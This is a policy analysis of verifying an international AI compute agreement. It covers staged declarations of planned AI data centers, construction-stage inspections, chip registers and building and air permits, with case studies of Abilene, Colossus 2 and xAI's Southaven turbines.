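Some large sites keep growing for years after their first buildings open. Amazon began clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024, and Epoch AI expects another 14 buildings to start there in March 2028, which would nearly double the site's capacity to 1,925 megawatts. A single notice from early 2024 would be four years old by then.

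The first notice should cover everything the owner plans on the land it controls, divided into phases. Each later phase above the limit would need its own notice when the owner signs the contracts for it. Deadlines that count back from first use should count from the day the first building starts running. If the whole Abilene campus had counted as one facility that opened when it was completed in November 2026, a 180-day notice would not have been due until May 5, 2026, by which time 255,000 H100-equivalents were already running there.

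The drawback is that owners must reveal long-term plans, some of which will change. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and then moved that capacity to other locations. Microsoft took over an adjacent 900-megawatt site with the same builder, Crusoe. The United States would have had to correct one notice and send another, and other governments might have suspected deception.

### Projects split into smaller parts

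Epoch AI's definition of a data center prevents the simplest way of splitting a project to avoid declaring it. But with a 30-megawatt limit, a company could still plan ten halls of 29 megawatts, put each in the name of a different subsidiary, and declare none of them. The rule should therefore treat a subsidiary's buildings as belonging to the company that controls it. It should also count buildings together if they will serve the same main user.

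A builder could also avoid a rule that combines buildings less than 10 kilometers apart by putting them 11 kilometers apart. The draft by Scher and colleagues also combines chips that are connected by more than 25 gigabits per second or networked to perform workloads together. The speed test suits the draft's very low limit, but ordinary data centers often have much faster links, so it would merge most of a cloud company's sites into one. The workload test is better for planned sites. Buildings at any distance would count as one if the owner plans to use them for the same training run.

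This rule would take a lot of work to apply. Investigators would have to trace owners and users, and Epoch AI notes that AI companies' deals to rent computing capacity are often secret. The rule would also combine barely related sites. If Crusoe operates both the OpenAI and the Microsoft site at Abilene, two competitors would appear in one declaration.

### Existing buildings converted to AI

Conversions can be fast, as Colossus 1 shows, and hard for outsiders to see. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Some conversions involve heavy construction. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017, changed to AI in early 2025, and was due to grow from 319 to more than 1,360 megawatts by late 2026. Others take up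 only part of a building. In Atlanta, xAI has about 12,400 Nvidia chips in a data center shared with other tenants, so outsiders cannot tell from the cooling equipment outside how much of the computing is xAI's.

The duty to give notice of a conversion should begin with the first contract to install AI chips in the building or to add power or cooling for them, if the planned AI equipment exceeds the size limit. The minimum notice of 180 days before the chips arrive would matter most for conversions. A cloud company with an empty hall and chips ready for delivery would have to leave both unused for up to six months, unless it had declared the hall as a possible AI site in advance.

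If the agreement exempted chip replacements within a declared AI data center, routine upgrades would not require advance notice. The chip register would still record them.

### Buildings without a tenant

Some developers start construction before they have signed a customer. Applied Digital broke ground on a 430-megawatt campus called Delta Forge 1 while it was still in talks with a possible customer, as Data Center International's *Applied Digital breaks ground on 430 MW ‘Delta Forge 1’ AI campus* reports. The company did not name the town or county, in part because of local resistance to its earlier projects.

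A developer should declare a building based on its planned power before it has a tenant, listing the tenant and chips as undecided. If the duty began only when a tenant signed, a state could let a friendly developer finish a large hall and name the user at the last moment. The developer should send an update when it signs a lease, and the update would also be due 180 days before any AI chips arrive.

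Some declared buildings would therefore never receive an AI chip. Developers would also lose some control over when a location becomes known. Confidential declarations would reduce that problem, but a developer that hides a site from its neighbors may not trust a foreign inspectorate to keep it secret.

### Speculative projects

A project should not need a declaration until it has a binding contract, a construction permit or cleared land. If an announcement were enough to require one, about two thirds of the notices for 2026 would have given the wrong opening year, judging by SynMax's figures. States could also easily hide a serious project among many doubtful ones.

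The exemption would reduce warning time somewhat. A government could spend years preparing a site, with studies, land options and grid requests, while calling it speculative. It would have to report only once it cleared the land, and by then a fast builder may need only eight more months. An annual summary of projects with a grid request above the limit, similar to the ten-year plans in the Additional Protocol, would recover some of this time. Its purpose would be to show which sites deserve attention, so it would not need to be accurate about each project.

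States should also have to report cancellations. Otherwise the list would fill with abandoned projects, and a state could later restart one under an old notice whose details no longer apply.

### One deadline or several

No single deadline would work well, though one would be simpler than staged notice. When the owner decides to build, it does not know which chips it will use and may not know the tenant. Six months before first use, it can answer most questions, but the building is nearly enclosed. Under staged notice, the owner would submit a short notice when the duty begins, the planned layout somewhat later, and the final layout and chip details shortly before installation.

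Land clearing at Abilene began ten months before a 180-day notice of first use would have been due, so a first-stage notice given when clearing began would have added ten months of warning. It would have added more than ten months at New Carlisle but only 53 days at Colossus 2. The early notice would add more time wherever the owner signed contracts before clearing the land.

The start of construction is a better deadline for the second stage than the one in the nuclear rule, which requires a questionnaire on the planned design 180 days before construction starts. At Colossus 2, a 180-day wait could have nearly doubled the eight months it took to open the first part. A deadline after construction starts would risk missing the period when inspectors can see inside, because some builders put up structures very quickly. According to SynMax, in 2025 Meta had its first structures standing eight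 weeks after it began clearing land for a site where it housed AI chips in large tents.

The final stage could come 90 days before the chips arrive, by which time the owner has normally ordered them. For the 24-month project, other governments would receive a first notice about 24 months ahead, the layout when construction starts, and the chip details three months ahead. For a 122-day conversion, the first notice would be due 180 days ahead, and the layout would follow about two months later, when work began.

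More deadlines mean more paperwork and more chances to miss one by accident. They also let a state send an almost empty first notice, as Iran did in 2018 for ship propulsion, and then stall. To prevent this, the agreement should specify the minimum content of the first notice and treat each missed stage as a separate breach. It would be easy to prove that a layout was overdue, since satellite images show when construction began.

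## What a declaration would contain and how it would be checked

If declarations of a planned data center are due in stages, a state can report each fact when the owner is likely to know it. Inspectors would compare the building with its declaration during construction.

### The contents of a declaration

Owners already keep much of this information to run their sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud companies record their chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth use, partly for billing. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the US government requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from "Data Center Validated End Users", which it has approved in advance to receive controlled chips. A declaration of a planned site would contain less information at first and become more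 detailed as the project advances.

| Item | Question it answers for an inspector | When the owner can state it |
|---|---|---|
| Location and site boundary | Where should inspectors and satellites look? | First notice |
| Owner, operator and main user | Who can open the doors, and who decides what the chips do? | Owner at first notice, the others sometimes only when a tenant signs |
| Planned power and its source | How much computing could the site support, and which power lines need meters? | Total at first notice, sources often later |
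| Cooling | Does the cooling capacity match the declared power? | Start of construction |
| Floor plan | Where could chips be, and does every room have a purpose? | Start of construction, with a final version 90 days before the chips arrive |
| Network links | Could the chips work with those at other sites? | Outside cables at the start of construction, internal network 90 days before the chips arrive |
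| Expected chips | How much computing capacity will the site have? | A range at first notice, type and number 90 days before arrival, serial numbers on delivery |
| Schedule | When must inspectors visit to see each part before workers cover it? | First notice, with updates |

The declaration should give the location as a map of all the land the owner controls, since a street address would not show where later phases will be built. It needs to name several companies because they have different roles. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe builds the data center, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

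A declaration should state the power for computing equipment separately from power for the rest of the site. It should also list every power source, including generators outside the site boundary, such as the gas turbines that xAI put across the state border from Colossus 2. Cooling capacity provides a partly independent check on the declared power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. If a site declares 100 megawatts of computing equipment but its cooling system can remove 200 megawatts of heat, inspectors should ask why. There may be an innocent reason, since owners install spare cooling for breakdowns and later expansion.

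Network links matter most if the agreement limits large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a training run spread over many groups. Inspectors would need the network plan to check that no extra cable bypasses the limit.

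Some early figures will be wrong, so the agreement should let states give ranges and correct errors without penalty. It should treat an omitted building or a knowingly false figure as a breach.

### Checking the building during construction

Baker and colleagues only briefly describe their idea of using design information verification to rule out hidden rooms in data centers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that owners could declare each room's function, and that unattended cameras and microphones could detect later construction. Together with nuclear practice, these suggestions point to at least three visits before a site opens.

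Inspectors would first visit while the foundations are open. They would look for basements, tunnels and cable ducts that are missing from the floor plan, before concrete covers them.

Inspectors would return when the walls and roof are up but the halls are still empty. They would measure the rooms to check that they account for the whole volume of the building. A hidden cluster needs electricity and cooling, and usually a network link, so inspectors would also follow the power cables, cooling pipes and optical fiber from where they enter the building to where they end. If a large power cable led to a storeroom, the owner would have to explain why.

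Shortly before the chips arrive, inspectors would compare the finished building with the final layout. They would test the meters and cameras, and photograph each room so that inspectors on later visits could notice changes.

Inspectors' visits should depend on the stage of construction, with the builder giving notice before it closes up a foundation or wall. Fixed intervals would not work well. At the quarterly rate of the IAEA's visits to Bushehr, inspectors would have seen Colossus 2 only about twice before its first building was running.

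After the site opens, inspectors would count the chips and check the serial numbers of a random sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also recommends watching the exits during a visit, so that staff cannot move chips out of rooms that inspectors have not yet reached. The sample can be small. If 1% of the declared chips are missing or fake, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300), almost regardless of the site's size. At Abilene, 1% is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s.

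The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognize a fake. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace equipment already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether machines work, examine labels for tampering and check the identity of their guides.

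Inspectors would need to search for hidden rooms even if they metered a site's power. If a site has 300 megawatts of computing equipment and inspectors can predict its power use to within 5%, the uncertainty is 15 megawatts. At Abilene's efficiency, that is enough to run about 18,500 undeclared H100-equivalents.

Even a perfect search of one building would miss secret chips kept in another. But Baker and colleagues point out that evading a weak check can expose a cheater to a stronger one. To build a hidden room, for example, a state would need architects, electricians and construction workers, any of whom might report it.

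### Differences from nuclear plants

A data center is easier to check than a nuclear facility in several ways. It consists mostly of a few kinds of space, such as computing halls, electrical rooms and offices, while nuclear facilities range from reactors to chemical plants full of pipes. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas a uranium plant handles gas and powder, which operators can measure only with some error. Inspectors can also meter a data center's power and cooling continuously.

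These measurements show how much work the equipment is doing but not what kind. Ansari notes that power data alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Computing also leaves no physical trace, so inspectors could not tell that an empty room had once held chips. By contrast, nuclear inspectors can find particles of uranium in a room long after the material has gone.

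The greatest difficulty is that owners replace the chips several times during a building's life. New Carlisle has about 818,000 H100-equivalents on 1,037 megawatts of power. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the Stargate site in Shackelford County, the same power would support about 3.1 million. If the cooling could handle the new chips, computing capacity could nearly quadruple with the same building and power supply. Inspectors can therefore work out a site's maximum power from a verified design, but they need the chip register to know its computing capacity.

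Data center layouts change often as owners move equipment and convert halls. The agreement could require new design information when an owner adds a wall, changes a room's function, or adds power, cooling or an outside network link. Routine chip replacements would go only into the register, because inspectors who received too many updates might miss the important ones.

### What early access allows

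An inspector who arrives after a building has opened can measure rooms and trace many cables, but cannot see under the floor or inside the walls without damaging them. The owner also has more reason to resist inspection, because by then the halls contain expensive equipment and confidential data.

Early access also makes it cheaper to install equipment. Electricians can put a meter on the supply to each hall before the power is on, and builders can place cameras to cover every door and loading dock. The architect can include a locked room for inspection equipment, with its own power and cables. If the site will also run ordinary computing or sensitive government work, the architect can put the AI chips in separate halls so inspectors never need to enter the other halls.

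Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit existing data centers with power sensors and some devices that intercept data between chips, although the strongest versions of those devices need redesigned hardware. If an owner has to switch off the chips during the work, each day of shutdown at a one-gigawatt site wastes about $14 million of the value of its servers and network equipment, based on Epoch AI's prices and a five-year equipment life.

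A data center planned now could open before the hardware to monitor it exists. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that states could verify rules on data center computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to develop monitoring hardware, install it in data centers and build a separate data center that both sides trust to analyze the results. Leaving an empty room and spare cable ducts for the hardware would cost little compared with rebuilding later.

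Ansari argues that the equipment should meet the IAEA's standard that tampering must leave evidence. The equipment need not be impossible to defeat, because a broken seal or a gap in a camera's recording would give inspectors a reason to visit.

### Trade secrets

Companies would worry most about revealing the layout of their computing halls, the design of their networks and the timing of chip orders. A competitor could use these facts to copy a design or estimate when a new model will appear. Inspectors might also steal more valuable secrets, such as the models themselves.

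Inspectors can do their most intrusive work, such as looking behind walls, during construction, when the risk to models is small because the building contains no working chips or data. They could still leave something behind, such as a listening device, so the owner's staff should accompany them, and both sides should examine any monitoring equipment before anyone installs it.

Owners could also have inspectors read floor plans and network diagrams on site, as in the nuclear system. Inspectors need to know where the network cables go, but not how the company's software uses them.

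States have accepted similar arrangements for more dangerous secrets. Under the New START treaty, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while soft covers hid the warheads' design, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Construction visits would still carry some risk, because an inspector can learn a good deal from a short visit. But governments accepted that risk for nuclear missiles, so trade secrets are a weak reason to reject construction visits altogether.

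### Military sites

A government may refuse to let foreign inspectors into a military data center, or even to confirm that it exists. Code 3.1, the nuclear precedent, is of little help here because it covers only peaceful facilities.

If an AI agreement exempted military sites, a state could avoid declaring a project by giving it to its defense ministry. The agreement would also exempt the projects that other governments fear most. Military data centers above the size limit should therefore be declared too, though inspectors could have less access to them. Inspectors might check the outer walls, the power supply and the computing halls while the host covered other equipment.

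Early notice makes inspection easier because the government can still choose where to build. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If an army puts its AI data center in a separate building with its own entrance, inspectors can reach it without crossing the rest of the base.

Some governments would still refuse. Scher and colleagues mention that an agreement could instead treat all AI data centers as military facilities, but that would bring more secrecy to sites that are now commercial. A state that insists on a complete exemption is probably not ready to accept a reliable limit on its computing capacity.

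### Declarations as target lists

On March 1, 2026, during the recent war in the Middle East, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage (Fortune, 2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* judges it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the Emirati sites.

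Iran attacked Amazon in Bahrain again on July 21 and claimed to have destroyed the company's main data hub there, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Iran said it was responding to US strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear plant, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). Goldman counts at least five data centers that Iran and the United States have attacked in the Gulf region, including one in Iran, in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*.

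The evidence for an attack in 2025 is weaker. Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* reports that Iran hit a Microsoft data center in Be'er Sheva, Israel, during the twelve-day war in June. But Goldman describes physical attacks on data centers as unique to 2026, and The Intercept (2026) calls the March strikes the first deliberate attack on private data centers.

The danger is therefore real, but Iran found its targets without a treaty declaration. It published its own list of 29 technology sites in the region. In April 2026 an Iranian general released a threat video with satellite images of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The campus was still under construction (Ynet, *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*), so leaving the plans out of a declaration would not have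 hidden it.

Anyone can already look up many of the largest sites in Epoch AI's catalog, which covers an estimated 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier count in which the catalog covered only 15% of leading AI chips. The two figures measure slightly different things, but public coverage seems to be growing fast. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies already know where the large data centers are. A list of locations would help a major power very little, but it could help a small state or an armed group find sites that are not on public maps.

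Other parts of the declaration would be more useful to an attacker than the location. A floor plan shows which transformer or cooling plant to hit, and the name of a military user provides a reason to attack. RUSI points out that armed forces cannot reliably tell whether an enemy uses a commercial data center, partly because cloud companies don't publish where they run their customers' work. A declaration that named the users could reveal this. It could also show that a site is purely civilian and therefore legally protected, but that might not deter an attacker. RUSI thinks Iran probably did not know whether the sites it struck were used for military work.

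The risk of attack is a good reason to restrict access to floor plans and users' names, but a weak reason to hide the locations of large sites. Iran refused to reveal its Isfahan enrichment plant after other declared sites were bombed, which suggests that some governments will disagree, especially if they expect an attack.

### Delay to construction

Visits would slow construction if builders had to wait for inspectors. Waiting two weeks at each of three stages would have added six weeks, or about a sixth, to the eight months it took to open the first part of Colossus 2. Companies racing their competitors would object, and so would their governments.

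Most of the delay from inspections is avoidable. As in the nuclear system, inspectors would have no veto over the design. The builder would announce a date for closing each foundation or wall, and if no inspector had come by that date, it could film the area and continue. Film is weaker evidence than a visit because, as Avellar and Grunewald warn, people can stage remote video inspections or fake them with AI. Inspectors should therefore attend the most important stages in person.

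The inspecting body would need enough staff for these visits. If companies build half of the 777 planned data centers that Sightline Climate counted, three visits to each would total almost 1,200. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips in data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. But that estimate dates from 2023, before most of these projects. The inspecting body might have to limit visits during construction to the largest sites at first.

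### Who would see the declaration

An agreement could publish declarations, share them among all parties or send them only to the inspecting body.

| Who sees it | Main advantage | Main drawback | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Journalists, researchers and local residents can spot missing sites | States outside the agreement and armed groups can read it too | Public notice of projects under the Espoo Convention |
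| All parties | Governments can compare it with their own intelligence and object early | Any party can leak it or use it to plan an attack | US and Soviet exchange of nuclear base locations |
| Only the inspecting body | Sensitive details reach the fewest people | Other governments may learn of a site too late to object | States' reports on nuclear facilities to the IAEA |

Publication would require little new disclosure from countries where permits and news reports already reveal most large projects, but much more from secretive governments, which might refuse to join for that reason. Its main benefit is that many more people could notice an omission. Baker and colleagues suggest getting part of this benefit without publication by letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has declared. A worker who noticed a missing hall could then tell inspectors.

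Sending declarations only to the inspecting body would protect secrets best, but it would defeat one purpose of early notice, since governments cannot negotiate over a project they do not know about. Inspectors would also have to judge the declarations without much of the evidence that governments hold. Baker and colleagues note that a state may trust a neutral inspector more than a rival, but that a neutral body takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major power. It may also leak secrets, as Iran complains the IAEA does, because states usually govern such bodies.

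The best rule would divide the declaration into a part for all parties and a part for inspectors only. All parties would receive the location, owner, planned power, range of expected chips and schedule, which is enough for them to compare the declaration with satellite images and raise an objection. Only inspectors would see the floor plan, network links and names of sensitive users, and the owner could require them to read the most sensitive pages on site. Each state could publish as much of its own declaration as it liked.

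## Building and environmental permits as public evidence of planned sites

A company usually needs approval from several authorities before it can build a large data center, and in many countries anyone can read at least part of the permit file. Other governments could search these files for sites that a state has not declared. They could also compare the files with a state's declaration, because a builder has to tell regulators how big its buildings are and how many generators it wants to run.

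### What each permit reveals

In the United States, local governments decide on land use and buildings, while state or local agencies issue most air and water permits. Off-site gas pipelines and power plants that serve a data center need their own permits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. The timings below are rough estimates for a project that takes about two years to build and gets its permits in the normal order.

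| Permit | What it reveals | What it usually leaves out | Filed before first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning or land-use approval | Site boundary, floor area, number of buildings, phases | User and chips | 2 to 3 years |
| Environmental assessment, where the law requires one | Expected power, water use and noise | User and chips | 2 to 3 years |
| Air permit | Number, type and size of generators or turbines | Power from the grid | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
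| Construction permit for stormwater | Area and date of land clearing | Equipment | About 2 years |
| Building permits | Layout, wiring and cooling of each building | Later phases | 1 to 2 years |
| Water permit | Volume of cooling water or wastewater | How customers share the water | 6 months to 2 years |

Large data centers typically take more than a year to start running after they get their permits, according to Sightline Climate research reported in Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* (2026).

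Zoning files are most useful for campuses built in phases, because an application may include a second phase that satellite images cannot show while the land is still forest. Floor area is a weak guide to computing capacity, since a warehouse can be just as large.

Air permits give the best evidence of how much power a planned site will use. Nearly every data center has diesel generators for power cuts, and in the United States their exhaust normally requires a permit. Owners often buy enough generators to run the whole site at its peak. Suppose a permit lists 50 generators of 3 megawatts each, for a total of 150 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times the peak power of its computing equipment for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for others. The computing equipment would then draw about 107 to 125 megawatts. At the efficiency of Stargate Abilene,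 that much power would support roughly 130,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents.

Estimating a site's power from its permitted backup generators gives too high a figure if some of them are spares, and too low a figure if the owner backs up only part of the site, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. In 2024, Abilene's developers received permission for 62 diesel generators and 10 gas turbines, according to The Texas Tribune. At 3 megawatts each, the diesel generators would supply 186 megawatts, less than a quarter of what the site's computing equipment could draw by late 2026.

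Water permits are harder to interpret. CTC Property applied to treat up to 13.5 million gallons of Memphis wastewater a day for cooling, according to the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025). Evaporating all of it would remove about 1,400 megawatts of heat. But xAI would share the water with a gas power plant and a steel mill, so the figure is a loose upper limit for its data center. CTC Property first discussed the treatment plant with the state in September 2024, and the state gave public notice of a draft permit seven months later.

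Air permits reveal more when a data center produces its own power, because they describe its main power source. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts at least 74 gas plants planned in the United States that would connect directly to data centers. Such sites may barely appear in grid connection requests, so an observer would depend more on their air permits.

### xAI's power plant in Southaven

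The gas turbines that power Colossus 2 are in Southaven, Mississippi, on land that the xAI subsidiary MZX Tech bought in July 2025. The fullest account of what happened next is *Complaint* (2026), which the NAACP, a civil rights organization, filed when it sued both companies for running turbines without a permit. The complaint is one side's case, but many of its figures come from emails between xAI's consultants and the state regulator.

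| Date | Turbines in Southaven | Official documents |
|---|---|---|
| July 29, 2025 | None | Letter exempting temporary turbines from permits |
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | None |
| September 10, 2025 | 18 planned, with 400.5 MW | Consultants' email to the regulator |
| October 10, 2025 | Installation under way | General construction permit |
| October 31, 2025 | 18, at least 9 of them running | None |
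| January 16, 2026 | At least 27 | Draft air permit for 41 turbines, about 1,200 MW |
| March 10, 2026 | At least 27 | Final air permit |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Regulator's count of 46 |

The regulator issued its exemption letter, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (Whitlock, 2025), four days after xAI asked for it. It accepted that the turbines were "mobile", because they would stay on trailers, and "temporary", because each would leave within twelve months. The letter did not give the turbines' number or capacity, so an outsider who read it would have learned that xAI planned to generate power at this address, but not whether it wanted 5 megawatts or 500.

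According to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *enSearch Online*, public comment on the site's draft air permit began on January 16, 2026. By then, the first part of Colossus 2 had been running for about three months. The permit therefore gave no advance notice of the opening, but it did show the site's eventual scale about five months before the computing equipment reached 946 megawatts.

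Public records requests can provide earlier evidence than permits. In August 2025, The Daily Memphian used one to obtain air pollution modeling that hinted at a permanent power plant, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven*. That was about five months before the draft permit. Foreign inspectors could not always make such requests, because some states, such as Tennessee and Virginia, give the right to request records mainly to their own citizens.

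An outsider could have estimated the capacity of Colossus 2 from the draft permit for its power plant. NAACP's *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit* gives the plant's capacity as about 1,200 megawatts. If that is 1.2 to 1.4 times the power used by the computing equipment, the equipment uses 857 to 1,000 megawatts. At 8.5 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, the site would have about 1.0 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated 946 megawatts and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, mainly from images and company statements.

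The close match is partly luck, because the permanent plant was still under construction and temporary turbines supplied much of the power. Epoch AI also expects the site to have 1,531 megawatts of computing equipment in early 2027, which is more than the permitted plant could supply. An estimate for that date based on the permit alone would be at least a third too low.

The number of temporary turbines was another source of error. xAI acknowledged 27 in January 2026. According to Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*, the regulator said that xAI added 19 more between late March and early May, for a total of 46. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that regulators' emails later gave the same number.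 At 13 to 25 megawatts each, the 13 turbines missing from the regulator's count in May could supply about 170 to 325 megawatts. xAI has since agreed to remove all 69 of its temporary turbines by July 2027.

xAI had done much the same at Colossus 1 in Memphis. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025, after the company had installed 35 without permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The public learned that xAI wanted to keep turbines there in the long term only when a newspaper obtained the permit application, as Hardiman, in *With xAI intending to keep turbines, community concerned about pollution*, describes.

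xAI says it did not need permits for temporary turbines. In October 2026, a federal judge ruled that the Southaven turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules and let the lawsuit continue, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), a blog that quotes CNBC's report. If higher courts agree, other builders will have less room to use this exemption. But a ruling more than a year after the first turbines arrived cannot restore the lost notice.

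Other companies have also installed equipment before getting permits. In Georgia, the developer ServerFarm put in 36 of 37 planned diesel generators before it had an air permit, according to S&P Global. It had filed an application, so an outsider could have read about the generators, but the state learned of the installation from aerial photos that local activists sent.

### How Epoch AI uses permits

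When Epoch AI learns of a site, it searches local permit databases. The files can include a precise address, the owner's name, the number of planned buildings and sometimes blueprints. Researchers calculate the site's power from the generators listed in the air permit and compare the result with the cooling equipment visible in images.

Permit data can also be used to test the method for estimating power from images. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI measured the fans on seven cooling towers and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

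Other sites are less clear. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. Where it could compare its cooling estimates with another figure, they were 77% to 118% of that figure. It expects its estimates of computing power demand to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. A site estimated at 30 megawatts could therefore easily be anywhere from 21 to 42 megawatts, which is too imprecise to prove that its owner exceeded a 30-megawatt limit.

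Permits also help predict schedules. In November 2025, Epoch AI used construction progress and the timelines in permit applications to forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would open in March 2026 and that the site would be complete by September 2027. It had no such completion date for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. Epoch AI considers permits one of the most reliable sources about future plans, but it warns that schedules and sizes change after companies file the permits. It gives no separate error rate for permits.

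Its catalog lists planned sites only once building has started, so it cannot show the number of projects that permits reveal before construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that researchers cannot rely on permits and company statements alone.

### Confidentiality agreements and unfamiliar names

Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before discussing a site. In Virginia, 25 of 31 localities with existing, approved or proposed data centers had such an agreement, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Wisconsin Watch found confidentiality agreements in four of seven large projects pending in Wisconsin. In Beaver Dam, officials helped keep a $1 billion Meta data center hidden for more than a year.

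Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) mostly delay disclosure, because the developer still needs permits and a zoning decision usually requires a public hearing. But secrecy can last until construction begins. Near Boyce, Louisiana, residents were still asking for basic information in August 2026 as Applied Digital started building on a 300-acre site, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

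Some governments have begun to restrict the practice. Spotlight PA (2026) used records requests to find at least eight such agreements signed by township, county and state officials in Pennsylvania. In August 2026, the governor banned them for data center projects at agencies under his control (Sun-Gazette, 2026), but his office did not say whether the ban affected towns.

A national government would still have to declare a site if the developer had an agreement with the town. The agreement would only make a missing declaration harder for outsiders to notice.

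A public permit may not name the company that will use the building. The Alabama Department of Environmental Management (2025) drafted an air permit for the "Dotier Data Center" in Montgomery and listed the owner as Dotier, LLC. An observer can still learn the site's location and the size of its generators, but needs other sources to identify the user. County land records sometimes help, because they show who owns each parcel.

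Suppliers' permits can reveal a project that its developer lists under a code name. In November 2026, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Permit Activity Search* listed an Amazon project as "Project Atlas JAN 200 Phase II". Two concrete companies had separate permits for plants they called "AWS", after Amazon's cloud business. The same list included an application by MZX Tech for "Project Mitchell" in Southaven and one for a "Prado AI Chickasaw Campus". A search for only "data center" would have missed all of these entries, which appeared among hundreds for chicken farms, schools and housing.

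### Exemptions and federal land

Many data centers avoid the most detailed air permits. Texas offers simplified permits for common small sources of pollution, such as gas stations and dry cleaners. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators. Regulators grant these permits quickly and often without the public knowing, a former Texas regulator told The Texas Tribune. The documents still exist, as they do for Abilene, but observers have less time to find them.

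In May 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed letting companies pour foundations and install pipes and wiring before they receive an air permit, according to Development Docket (2026). Virginia had issued similar guidance in January. If companies respond by applying later, an air permit that now gives up to two years of notice might give only one.

While some rules are loosening, Nixon Peabody's *Water, air and backup power permitting pinch points for AI facilities* (2026) describes states and localities scrutinizing water use and generator emissions more closely, which should produce more detailed permit files.

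Federal land is a larger gap because local zoning rules generally do not apply there. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to offer federal land for them. The Energy Department selected four of its sites, and the Air Force invited companies to lease land at five bases. The agencies advertised for developers, so these projects were public knowledge. A data center that the military built for itself could be much harder to find, because the government could classify its plans.

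### What foreign observers can read in other countries

China requires companies to register most investment projects on an official online platform before construction. The registration typically includes the company's name, the location, the planned investment and a short description, and local governments publish many of these entries. A data center that uses at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, or about 0.6 megawatts on average, also needs an energy review before building starts. Some provinces publish the review results, including expected electricity use and the number of server racks. A site approved for one billion kilowatt-hours a year could draw an average of 114 megawatts.

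In July 2025, Bloomberg journalists used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to identify 39 planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, whose owners intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips. The documents did not show that the companies could obtain the chips, which US export controls barred them from buying. Projects involving state secrets stay off the platform. Officials can also remove entries or block foreign users, so an observer would need to copy the records regularly.

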